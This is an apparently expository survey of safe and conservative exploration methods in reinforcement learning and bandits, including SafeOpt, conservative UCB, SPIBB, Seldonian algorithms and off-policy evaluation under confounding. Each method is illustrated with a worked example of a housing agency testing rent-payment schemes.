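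In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, a version with Gaussian processes incurred no safety costs, while a variant that did not account for the model's uncertainty incurred some. For robots that navigate by camera, As and colleagues used neural networks, to which the proof does not apply. This version broke the limits much less often than the methods it was compared with in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must avoid hazards. In three harder tasks with rare rewards, it broke a limit once. But its first 200,000 steps of data, less than 5% of the total, were collected with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. In a five-year rent trial, 5% would be three months with no limit on evictions.

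*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a safe but mediocre prior policy as a fallback. Before each action, its algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to the worst plausible cost of taking the action and then following the prior policy to the end. If the total reaches the limit, SOOPER uses the prior policy instead.

Suppose the agency runs a year-long trial with 1,000 households and allows 300 evictions (2.5% a month). It expects at most 35 evictions a month on the new version and 22 on the current scheme. After eight months there have been 190 evictions. One more month on the new version and three on the current scheme would bring the total to at most 190 + 35 + 66 = 291, so the trial continues. If there are 32 evictions in the ninth month, the same calculation gives 222 + 35 + 44 = 301, which is over the limit, so the agency returns to the current scheme.

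SOOPER plans with simulated episodes that end whenever the prior policy would have to take over. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from there, so it learns to avoid handing over control when it can safely earn more itself. Because it pursues reward from the start, its regret over the whole run is sublinear. With high probability, its expected cost also stays within the limit in every episode.

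The proof relies on the strong assumption that, from every state, the prior policy is at least as safe as the best allowed policy. For the agency, the current scheme would have to be the safer choice even for households whose landlords had got used to direct payment.

To test SOOPER, Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies in simulators that they had made different from the environments where learning then continued. SOOPER was the only method that always stayed within the limits across five tasks, each run five times. On a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around tyres, it earned about twice the reward of the prior policy and stayed within the limit in all five runs. The tested versions of SOOPER estimate uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks, so the evidence for their safety is experimental.

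Checking every plausible model is usually impossible. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw a finite number of models at random and require the policy to satisfy a slightly stricter limit under each. With enough models, at least one is probably close to the true model. They prove that, with high probability, the expected cost then stays within the real limit in every episode.

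"Enough" can be a very large number. Their formula requires at least

log δ / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

models, where n is the number of values that describe a state, B limits how far the truth can be from the initial model, and φ grows as the required closeness gets stricter. With δ = 0.05 and B = 2, and even if φ is zero, this is about 8,900 models for n = 4. For n = 45, the size of the observations in their own race-car test, it is more than 10³⁹.

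Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice. Their method stayed within its limits on the pendulum and cart tasks over five runs, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded them on both tasks. Their method also stayed within the limit in three runs on a real car.

### The best setting within reach

An agent that expands its safe set step by step finds the best setting it can reach from its seed, which may not be the best safe setting. Sui and colleagues define this target by starting with the seed, adding every setting the agent could certify if it knew each outcome in the set to within ε, and repeating until nothing new qualifies. The best setting in the resulting set is the ε-reachable maximum.

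Suppose average welfare is 0.63 at £650, falls to 0.54 at £740 because tenants gradually lose another benefit, and then rises to 0.70 at £900. A payment of £900 is safe and better than any payment below £650, but the agency can't reach it without certifying payments that put welfare below the threshold. If the agency can measure welfare only to within 0.02, it stops at about £710, where welfare is 0.57. Even if welfare dipped only to 0.56, the agency couldn't reach £900, although every payment along the way would be safe.

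Choosing tests more cleverly does not let an agent reach every safe policy. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) notes that an agent can't expect to discover disconnected safe policies if finding them means running policies that may be unsafe. Vignola and colleagues' reward guarantee likewise covers only policies connected to the initial ones by a continuous path of safe policies. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) warns that with a poor seed and cautious tuning, the search may never leave the initial safe region.

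Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) cross such gaps in *GoSafe* by interrupting trials. Their algorithm first learns the states from which a backup policy can keep the system safe. It then tries settings outside the safe set and switches to the backup before the system leaves those states. They tested this on a real pendulum attached to a rotating arm, where a computer can monitor the motion and intervene in time. The agency could try £900 this way only if arrears rose early enough for a return to £500 to prevent evictions.

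Yang and colleagues also mention the option of starting again inside the other region. If another city already pays £900 without harm, its records could serve as a second safe seed, provided the two cities' tenants and landlords respond similarly.

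## How can an agent budget its losses against a default policy?

SafeOpt never tries a payment that might push average welfare below the threshold, however few households are in the trial. An agent with a budget can try such a payment if it has saved enough to cover the worst result. It doesn't have to assume that similar settings have similar results, so it can test a version unlike anything the agency has run before. It does need a default policy it can always return to.

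*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduced the problem using the example of a company that wants to test new web pages but can't afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point.

### The budget

Let μ₀ be the default's average reward and α the share of it that the agent may give up. After every round t, the agent must satisfy

Σₛ μ(aₛ) ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t,

where μ(aₛ) is the average reward of the option chosen in round s. The budget is the left side minus the right side, and it must never be negative.

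In the rent example, let a round be one household for one month, with μ₀ = 0.60 and α = 0.10. The agency needs an average of at least 0.54 per round. Each round of the current scheme adds 0.06 to the budget, and a trial that scores 0 uses 0.54, so nine rounds of the current scheme offset one worst-case trial. In a month with 10,000 households, the agency could put 1,000 of them on an untested version and still average 0.54 if all 1,000 scored 0.

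A version that averages 0.56 is worse than the current scheme but still adds 0.02 per round, so the constraint alone would let the agent use it forever. The constraint also does not cover evictions, which would need their own limit, and it allows past gains for some households to offset losses to others.

### Conservative UCB, line by line

UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", is a standard bandit algorithm that always picks the option with the highest upper bound. Conservative UCB checks the budget first. Its inputs are the number of new options K, the default's average μ₀ and the permitted chance of failure δ. In each round, it does the following:

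1. It sets both bounds for the default to μ₀.
2. For every other option, it computes a margin of error. The simplest choice is √(2 log(Kn³/δ)/n), where n is the number of times it has tried the option. The upper bound is the option's average plus the margin. The lower bound is the average minus the margin, or 0 if that is negative.
3. It proposes the option with the highest upper bound.
4. It adds up the lower bounds of all its past choices and of the proposed one, then subtracts (1 − α)μ₀t. The result is a cautious estimate of what the budget would be after the proposed choice.
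5. If the estimate is at least 0, it takes the proposed option. Otherwise, it takes the default.

An untried option has a lower bound of 0, so the first trial has to wait until round 10, when 9 × 0.60 + 0 − 10 × 0.54 = 0. The fourth step uses the latest bounds even for old choices. The algorithm therefore counts early trials as total losses at first, and gives them more credit as results come in. Suppose there is one new version, its results average 0.66, and δ is 0.05:

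| Trials so far | Lower bound on the new version | Default rounds needed to cover them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 450 |
| 200 | 0.23 | 1,049 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 1,630 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 1,354 |
| 4,000 | 0.54 | 0 |

The agent needs about 1,630 default rounds in total, so it earns 98 fewer welfare points than it would have by using the new version throughout. It has to build up its budget with these rounds only because it doesn't know that every trial adds 0.12 to the budget from the start.

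### Saving first or saving as needed

A simpler method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, plays the default until it has built up enough budget to cover the worst-case regret of ordinary UCB over the whole run, then switches to UCB permanently. That regret grows roughly as √(Kn) over n rounds, so the first phase takes about √(Kn)/(αμ₀) rounds. In the worst case, this phase multiplies the regret by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀), about 17 for the agency.

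Conservative UCB has regret of order √(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀), where L is a logarithmic factor, so the constraint adds only the second term. For four new versions over ten years, the worst-case regret is about 36,500 points with BudgetFirst and 2,260 with Conservative UCB, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better. Any algorithm that respects the constraint has, in some environment, regret of at least order K/(αμ₀) or √(Kn), whichever is larger. This holds even if the agent only has to meet the constraint at the end of the run. In their simulations, though, an algorithm that only had to meet it at the end did very well, because it could explore early.

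Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, later showed that saving first is not a bad idea in itself. BudgetFirst simply saves too much. After t rounds of exploring, an ordinary algorithm has lost at most about C√t compared with the best option, where C² is roughly the number of options. The best option, meanwhile, exceeds the required level by Δ₀ + αμ₀ in every round, where Δ₀ is its advantage over the default. The agent's shortfall is therefore at most

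C√t − (Δ₀ + αμ₀)t,

which rises at first, reaches a peak of order C²/(Δ₀ + αμ₀), and then falls. The agent only has to save enough for the peak. With four options and a Δ₀ of 0.06, that is about 33 points, or 560 default rounds, whether the run lasts one year or ten.

The resulting regret is of order √(Kn) + KΔ₀/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)), which matches a sharper lower bound in the same paper. The second term is small when the default is nearly as good as the best option, because waiting then loses little reward. For the agency, it is 8.3 points per version if the best version beats the default by 0.06, and 1.5 if it does so by 0.006. To use this method, the agency would have to know Δ₀ in advance, which is what the experiment is meant to find out. Yang, Wu and colleagues also give an algorithm that doesn't need Δ₀. It checks lower confidence bounds as it goes, like Conservative UCB, and its regret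 is of the same order.

### Adversarial rewards and an unknown default

These results assume that each option has a fixed average reward. If the new options have adversarial rewards and only the default still gives a fixed μ₀, the new options' past averages don't predict their next rewards. The agent can still stay within the constraint by exploring only when it has already received enough reward to meet the constraint even if the next trial yields nothing. This method adds regret of order K/(αμ₀)², or about 278 points per version instead of 17. Wu and colleagues did not know whether the larger regret is unavoidable or due to their algorithm or proof.

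Later work reduces the loss against the default when the default varies its actions. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) reports a 2025 result by Müller and colleagues in which the expected loss against the default stays constant and adversarial regret is close to √T over T rounds. The default must give every action some chance of selection, so that the agent learns about the alternatives while following it. An agency that puts everyone on one scheme does not meet this condition.

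If the default's average reward is unknown, Conservative UCB puts confidence bounds on it too, and uses the upper bound to calculate how much total reward it must collect. In the regret bound of Wu and colleagues, this only raises one constant from 6 to 7. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) covers agents that learn only which of two options people prefer. Such an agent must know which option is the default and have a bound on a gap in quality, but it doesn't need a score for the default.

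*Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) uses past data to improve the agent's estimates but not to increase its starting budget, even for an agency with years of records. Someone outside the algorithm can instead grant a starting reserve. A reserve of 54 welfare points would let the agency run 100 worst-case trials before it had saved any points, but the running total could then fall up to 54 points below the usual requirement.

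The constraint so far concerns average rewards, so bad luck can still push the actual total below the limit. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) guarantees with certainty that the rewards actually received meet the limit. The added regret doesn't grow with the length of the run. This guarantee is possible because the default's reward is a known constant, as with a bank deposit, or at least lies in a known range above zero. Some households score 0 even on the current scheme, so the agency couldn't offer this guarantee household by household.

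### Learning across different households

In a contextual bandit, the agent sees a description of each case before it chooses. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the average reward is a sum of known features, such as rent, arrears and payment date, multiplied by unknown weights. A result for one household therefore helps the agent estimate the reward for others.

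Their algorithm, CLUCB, keeps a set of weights that are plausible given the data. It proposes the option that looks best under the most favourable weights, then checks whether that option stays within the budget under the least favourable ones. The limit on the number of default rounds doesn't depend on the length of the run, but it grows with the square of the number of features. With ten features and the noise terms set to 1, the limit is 190,000 household-months (19 months for the whole city), even without its logarithmic factor. Years of data on the default may not help much, because they show how the current scheme performs but not the effects of features that never varied.

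In practice, these algorithms stay on the default longer than they need to. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) tested a version of Conservative UCB that was given the true budget. Its regret was almost as low as that of unconstrained UCB, so most of the extra regret came from loose estimates of the budget rather than from the constraint itself. Their own algorithm estimates the budget from the total reward received, with an allowance for chance, instead of adding up a separate lower bound for every past choice. When the most promising option is too risky, it looks for another option that fits the budget and might beat the default. Of 70 simulated problems, they reported the one where the new algorithm had the smallest advantage, and it still cut regret by more than half.

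They also considered a manager who checks the total only at fixed intervals. The agent can then explore first and make up its losses later, as long as returning to the default would restore the budget by the next check. With a monthly check, the agency could run its 1,000 worst-case trials on the first day. If the intervals are long enough, the constraint adds nothing to the regret bound. If the manager can check at any time, the agent has to satisfy the constraint in every round.

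A stricter rule forbids saving. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) require every choice to have an expected reward of at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. The agency could then test only versions it already had reason to believe averaged 0.54 or more.

### When the default no longer restores the budget

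In an MDP, a trial can change the agent's state. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) gives the first analysis of conservative exploration in this setting.

They require that, with high probability, the expected total for the sequence of policies the agent has chosen never falls below the required share of the baseline's expected total. The most natural requirement would compare actual totals instead, but even the best possible policy can fail it through bad luck. For example, the first household on it might lose its home for reasons unrelated to the scheme. Allowing for luck would require slack of order √t, which keeps growing.

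The budget may also keep falling after the agency returns to the baseline. Suppose a trial leaves a household two months behind on rent, and its welfare score under the current scheme is 0.45 for the four months it takes to catch up. The requirement is still 0.54, so the budget falls by another 0.09 in each of those months. The agency then needs six normal months at 0.60 just to recover the 0.36 it lost after the trial ended.

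The CUCRL2 algorithm checks its loss budget before it explores. It estimates the environment from all its data, including data from the baseline, and finds the policy that looks best under optimistic assumptions. It then calculates a pessimistic total reward for that policy and all earlier ones, subtracting an allowance for the possibility that each began in a bad state. If the total is high enough to meet the constraint, it runs the new policy for a period whose maximum length is set in advance. Otherwise, it runs the baseline. In an inventory simulation, CUCRL2 never broke the constraint, while the same algorithm without the budget check often did early on.

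Because of this extra caution, CUCRL2 may need to follow the baseline for a number of steps that grows as √T over T steps, whereas in a bandit that number grows at most logarithmically. CUCRL2 also requires an ergodic environment, meaning here that every policy eventually reaches every state. A household that can never rent again violates this assumption. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether conservative exploration is possible without it.

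The problem is much easier if the environment resets after each episode. The number of baseline episodes then grows only logarithmically. Yang, Wu and colleagues later reduced the bound on added regret by a factor of about SH², where S is the number of states and H is the length of an episode. With 100 household states and 12-month episodes, that makes the bound about 14,400 times smaller.

### A limit for each episode

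If the constraint applies only to a running total, the agent can build up gains over the default policy across many episodes and then lose them all in one. When each episode is a patient or a household, a single patient or household may bear most of the risk. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires every episode's expected reward to stay above a threshold, with high probability.

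The StepMix algorithm starts each episode with the baseline and switches to a more promising policy as early as its lower bounds allow. Suppose an episode is one household's year. The current scheme earns 12 × 0.60 = 7.2, and the threshold is 90% of that, or 6.48. If the agent counts a month on an untested version as worth nothing, one such month reduces the total to 6.6 and two reduce it to 6.0. StepMix would use the new version in December and, with a probability of 20%, in November as well, for an expected total of 6.48. As the lower bounds improve, the switch happens earlier in the year.

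A variant called EpsMix instead draws one policy at random for the whole episode, so it meets the threshold only on average over the draw.

For both algorithms, the constraint only adds a term to the regret that is constant up to logarithmic factors, whereas in the CMDP algorithm DOPE the safety margin divides the whole regret bound. The difference arises because the baseline constraint limits the same quantity that the agent is trying to maximise, so it stops restricting the agent once the agent has found a policy that is clearly better than the baseline. A limit on evictions, however, can keep restricting the agency forever, as it did when the best mix of schemes A and B used up the whole allowance.

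Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, make the rule stricter within each episode. They add up the expected loss from every action that is worse than the baseline's, and better actions later in the episode can't cancel it. They also update the baseline as the agent learns, so if the agent discovers a better treatment, the next patient must get that treatment or one almost as good.

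An agent under this rule could use up its allowance early in every episode and never learn about states that occur late. The algorithm therefore records the state where it had to stop exploring. In later episodes, it follows the baseline until it reaches that state again, then resumes exploring. The stretches of exploration from these episodes together make up one full episode of exploration. In sepsis and HIV treatment tasks, the agent learned about as efficiently as existing algorithms and broke the limit much less often.

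The proof assumes that any single exploratory action, followed by a return to the baseline, causes a loss of at most half the allowance for the episode. That may be reasonable when the agency changes the payment date for a household that is up to date with its rent. But a household that already has an eviction notice could lose its home because of one month on the wrong version.

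## When can logged data justify replacing a policy?

An agent with a loss budget still learns about a new version by running it on tenants. But the agency also has years of records of its caseworkers' decisions, which might show whether a new policy is better before any household is on it. Conservative policy improvement uses such records to decide whether to replace the current policy. For a permitted loss ζ and a permitted chance of error δ, it requires

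Pr(J(π_new) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where J is a policy's expected total reward and π_b is the baseline policy.

The records must contain some variation. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* that such methods implicitly rely on a baseline that already explores enough. So suppose the current scheme lets caseworkers choose whom to pay, and they pay the landlord in 25% of cases and the tenant in the rest.

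### Mixing in a little of the new policy

The oldest of these methods is conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford (2002) introduced in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Instead of switching to a new policy π′, the agent follows it in a random share α of its decisions:

π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′.

The policy advantage, A, is the average gain from letting π′ choose one action and then going back to π. The average covers the states that π visits. A policy with a positive advantage can still do harm if it leads to states that π rarely reaches and then chooses badly there. Kakade and Langford limit this harm with the inequality

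J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ α/(1 − γ) · [A − 2αγε/(1 − γ(1 − α))],

where ε is the largest average gain or loss from π′ in any single state. The second term in the brackets is the penalty for reaching unfamiliar states, and it vanishes as α approaches zero. With a monthly discount factor of 0.99 and an ε five times as large as A, the bound rules out a loss only if α is at most 0.11%. That is 11 of the agency's 10,000 households.

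The algorithm also needs to restart from states drawn from a distribution the designer chooses. A simulator can do this, but the agency can't put a household back into arrears. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) found in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* that even on a 4 by 4 grid, conservative policy iteration would need more than the 1,400 runs they plotted before changing the policy once.

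According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), no version of the method keeps its guarantee at every step when value estimates are approximate. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) develop a related theory for agents that learn a model of their environment with neural networks. They show that improvement is steady if each update stays close enough to the current policy. Their algorithm matched or beat strong standard methods on 57 Atari games, but it learns by playing rather than from logged data.

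### Reweighting old decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's value from decisions made under an old one. It multiplies each logged result by an importance weight, which is the probability of the logged action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Here are four logged decisions, reweighted for a policy that pays the landlord half the time and for one that always does:

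| Logged payment | Welfare | Weight, landlord 50% | Weighted welfare | Weight, landlord 100% | Weighted welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Tenant | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Tenant | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Landlord | 0.80 | 2 | 1.60 | 4 | 3.20 |
| Average | 0.65 | | 0.70 | | 0.80 |

The estimates are right on average, but the one for the 100% policy depends entirely on a single household. If that household had scored 0.40 instead of 0.80, the log's average would fall by 0.10, the estimate for the 50% policy by 0.20, and the estimate for the 100% policy by 0.40.

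When a policy makes a series of decisions, the weights multiply. The average squared weight is roughly the number of logged records that carry as much information as one direct trial of the new policy:

| Share paid to landlords under the new policy | One decision | Twelve monthly decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (as now) | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 32 |
| 75% | 2.3 | 26,000 |
| 100% | 4 | 17 million |

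If caseworkers decide separately each month whether to pay the landlord, ten years of records on 10,000 households probably don't include one whose landlord received all twelve payments in a year. The agency can therefore use the records to evaluate small changes to its current policy, or changes that last a month or two, but not a year of a very different policy.

### Testing a lower bound

High-confidence policy improvement turns these estimates into a decision. The user sets the lowest acceptable performance, usually that of the current policy, and the permitted chance of error δ. The algorithm searches a fifth of the data for one promising candidate. It then uses the rest to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value:

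Ȳ − s√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

Here n is the number of records in the test, Ȳ is the average of the weighted rewards after each is capped at c, and s is the standard deviation of the capped rewards. Capping can only lower the estimate, so the bound remains valid. If the bound reaches the required level, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the agency keeps its current policy.

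Suppose households whose landlords are paid directly have an average reward of 0.66, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the current policy averages 0.60. To judge one month of paying every landlord directly, the agency sets δ at 0.05 and c at 4, the largest possible weighted reward. With 3,000 records, 2,400 of them used in the test, the lower bound is about 0.58, which is below the current policy's average, so the algorithm finds no solution. With 10,000 records, the lower bound is about 0.62, so the new policy passes.

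The algorithm tests only one candidate policy because each additional test adds another chance of error. Running the whole procedure repeatedly also adds chances of error. The 2015 paper bounded the probability of at least one error in k rounds at 2δ, but Thomas (2017) corrected the bound to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*.

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on a small grid, a standard car-control problem and an advertising task built from a large company's data. On the car problem, the bound above needed 900 runs to find an improvement, while bounds based on approximations needed fewer, sometimes as few as 50. The error rate was zero on two tasks and below 0.6% on the third, where 5% was allowed on each. All the guarantees depend on the environment continuing to behave as it did when the data were collected.

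A candidate policy can fail because the data are weak for only some kinds of household. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets the learner abstain for those households and assigns them the baseline policy before the test. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. Daoudi and colleagues use importance weights to check a loss budget during live exploration.

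### Choosing what counts as harm

A test of average welfare could approve a policy that raises both welfare and evictions. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, let the user define the harm separately. Their paper, published in *Science*, calls an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

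Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the data, a(D) is the solution the algorithm returns, and g is positive when that solution behaves unacceptably. For the agency, g could be the eviction rate under the new policy minus the rate under the current one. The agency only has to recognise an eviction in its records and doesn't have to know in advance how many evictions each policy would cause. The algorithm again uses one part of the data to pick a candidate and another part to test it.

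In one experiment, researchers predicted the university grades of 43,303 students in Brazil from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 of each other, with about 95% probability.

A second experiment used a detailed simulator of human metabolism to adjust insulin doses for type 1 diabetes. Although the standard algorithm was penalized for low blood sugar, it often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. The comparison supports the agency's decision to limit evictions separately.

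The paper presents these applications as proofs of principle, and the framework doesn't cover harms the user never thought of. Bounding rare harms also takes a lot of data. If paying every landlord would lower monthly evictions from 2.0% to 1.8%, the agency would need about 48,000 test records, nearly five months of its caseload, for the upper bound to fall to 2.0%, even with the usual normal approximation. Those records would cover only evictions in the month of the decision.

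### Copying the baseline where data are thin

The amount of data that importance weighting needs can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, avoid this by estimating a model of the environment and changing the policy only where the model has enough data behind it. Their method, SPIBB, counts how often each action a appears in the log for each state s. If the count N(s, a) is below a threshold N∧, it sets

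π_new(a | s) = π_b(a | s).

The remaining probability goes to whichever well-recorded action has the highest estimated value.

Suppose the log has 1,000 decisions about households with an eviction notice: 700 payments to the tenant, 270 to the landlord and 30 emergency grants. With a threshold of 100 decisions per action, SPIBB keeps giving grants 3% of the time, even if all 30 households that received them kept their homes. It assigns the other 97% to whichever form of payment looks better. A variant can also reduce the use of rarely tried actions. This variant usually did better in experiments, but it has no guarantee.

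SPIBB's main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy loses no more than

ζ = 4V_max/(1 − γ) · √((2/N∧) log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)) − G,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, V_max is the largest possible total reward, and G is the improvement the model predicts. For the agency, with 300 household states, four versions of the scheme and a discount factor of 0.99, current total welfare is about 60 points. Even to limit the loss to one point when G is zero, the threshold would have to be about 700 billion records for each action in each state. A newer bound in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) reduces this to about 60 billion.

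Researchers therefore usually pick a threshold by hand, often between 3 and 20, and test whether it works. On a 5 by 5 grid, Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random datasets and trained a policy on each. An ordinary algorithm often learned disastrous policies because it relied on actions that appeared only once or twice in the data. Even in its worst 1% of runs, SPIBB almost always did at least as well as the baseline. In random environments with a very good baseline, every other method they tested was unsafe in its worst runs. These results are good evidence for the copying rule, but they don't guarantee that a threshold of 10 would be safe in a rent scheme.

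Engelen and colleagues reduce the data needed by pooling records from situations that share the same unknown probabilities. If a late payment had the same effect on ten types of household, the agency could combine all ten sets of records. In their tests, pooling records and ruling out actions that can't be optimal together cut the data needed by several orders of magnitude. But the designer has to know which probabilities are equal, and landlords may not treat all ten types of household alike.

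Copying also preserves any harm the baseline does. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) therefore builds a robust shield from the same log and uses it to remove overly risky actions from both the baseline and the new policy. In a Pacman maze with 118,000 states, the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs. The advantage was largest with small datasets.

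### When nobody has measured the harm at every step

Most offline methods for safe reinforcement learning require a cost for every logged step. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) requires only comparisons between pairs of short clips, marking which looks safer, and 200 judgements of whether an episode exceeded its harm budget. A model learns from the comparisons to score whole episodes, and the 200 judgements are used to set the cut-off score for keeping an episode. A policy then learns to imitate the episodes that remain.

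The procedure can certify that at most a quarter of the selected episodes are over budget, with at most a 10% chance of issuing a false certificate. The certificate covers the training data, not the policy trained on them. The policies stayed within budget on 12 of 15 simulated tasks, but the procedure issued a certificate on only four, so at least eight of the safe results had no certificate.

### Factors missing from the log

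All these uses of old decisions assume that the log contains everything that influenced both the decision and its result. Suppose caseworkers know from phone calls which landlords are patient, and mostly pay those landlords directly. They don't record this. Suppose also that paying the landlord raises the eviction rate by half a percentage point for everyone. In this version of the example, half of all payments go to landlords:

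| Landlord (not recorded) | Payment to | Households | Evictions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Landlord | 4,000 | 40 | 1.0% |
| Patient | Tenant | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Impatient | Landlord | 1,000 | 35 | 3.5% |
| Impatient | Tenant | 4,000 | 120 | 3.0% |

The log records only whether the landlord was paid directly and whether the household was evicted. Of the 5,000 households whose landlords were paid directly, 75 were evicted (1.5%), compared with 125 of the other 5,000 (2.5%). Paying every landlord directly would raise monthly evictions from 200 to 225, but applying the 1.5% rate to all 10,000 households wrongly predicts a fall to 150. The rate was lower with direct payment only because those payments went mostly to patient landlords.

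The error is in the importance weights. Judging by the log, each landlord had a 50% chance of direct payment, so each eviction after a direct payment gets a weight of 2, for a total of 75 × 2 = 150. The true chances were 80% for patient landlords and 20% for impatient ones. The correct weights are therefore 1.25 and 5, which give 40 × 1.25 + 35 × 5 = 225.

More data of the same kind would only make the agency more confident in the wrong answer. SPIBB would not fall back on the baseline, because both actions have thousands of records. A Seldonian test that defined harm as evictions would approve the change once the log was large enough. Pre-trial risk assessment has the same problem, since judges may respond to things that nobody writes down.

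### How wrong could the weights be?

One response is to assume a limit on the influence of unrecorded factors and calculate the worst case. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, set this limit with a number Γ, the largest factor by which the true odds of each choice may differ from the odds in the log. In the example, the logged odds of direct payment are 1 to 1 and the true odds are 4 to 1 or 1 to 4, so Γ is 4. The log is then consistent with anything from 94 to 375 evictions if the agency pays every landlord. To rule out an increase from the current 200 evictions, the agency would have to assume a Γ of at most about 1.67.

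Hess and colleagues choose the policy with the best worst case and extend the method to find policies that improve on a baseline. Kallus and Zhou (2018) had earlier compared policies with a baseline in this way in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*. They tested their method on hormone replacement therapy and checked it against a randomised experiment. They found that unrecorded factors could lead existing methods to recommend harmful treatment.

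The ranges can widen quickly over a series of decisions. If the true weight can be 2.5 times the logged one each month, as it is here for impatient landlords, the error over a year could reach a factor of about 60,000. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) get more useful ranges by assuming that unrecorded factors mainly affect a single decision. They argue that this is reasonable in some medical settings, including their simulated sepsis example. The assumption would not suit caseworkers who use what they know about a landlord every month.

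The agency would have to rely on its caseworkers' account of how they decide to choose a value of Γ, because, as *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) notes, limits on unrecorded factors can't be tested with observational data. If plausible values of Γ give a wide range of estimates, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting the evaluation until further data resolve the problem. The agency could get such data by using a lottery to choose the form of payment for some households and recording the odds. The weights would then be correct, but the agency would again be experimenting on tenants.

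## What has to be known before the first experiment?

Before the agency runs a lottery on new payment levels, it has to give its algorithm several numbers. The safety theorems take these numbers as true and don't check them. Methods that grow a safe set need the following inputs in addition to the safe seed:

| Input | What goes wrong if it is false | What safe trials can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness limit (the Lipschitz constant L) | The agent certifies unsafe settings | That L is too low, but never that it is high enough |
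| Bound B on the complexity of the unknown function | The confidence bounds are too narrow | A minimum for B, but no maximum |
| Noise level | The agent mistakes luck for a real effect | The noise at settings already tried |
| Form of the statistical model | There may be no valid value of B | Whether the model fits at settings already tried |

### The £50 step with the wrong limit

SafeOpt certified every payment from £450 to £550 because the agency assumed that changing the payment by £1 can't change average welfare by more than 0.001. Suppose the true limit is 0.002. A £50 change can then lower average welfare by 0.002 × 50 = 0.10, from 0.60 to 0.50, below the threshold of 0.55. With the correct limit, SafeOpt would have certified only payments from £475 to £525. SafeOpt's guarantee doesn't cover this mistake, however many households are in the trial.

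Safe results can't rule the mistake out. If a trial at £525 gives 0.61, the agency knows that L is at least 0.0004, but welfare could still fall steeply at payments it hasn't tried. Statisticians have methods for estimating L, but *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* objects that these methods need trials, and those trials already have to be safe. The agency might not find out that 0.001 was too low until households at £450 averaged 0.50.

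### How complex can the unknown function be?

The second input is harder to interpret. A Gaussian process relies on a kernel, a formula for how similar outcomes are at two settings. A common choice is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the settings and ℓ is the length scale, roughly the distance over which outcomes stay similar. This kernel forms a smooth bump when plotted around one setting. We can add up bumps of different heights, some negative, to build a large family of functions called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space.

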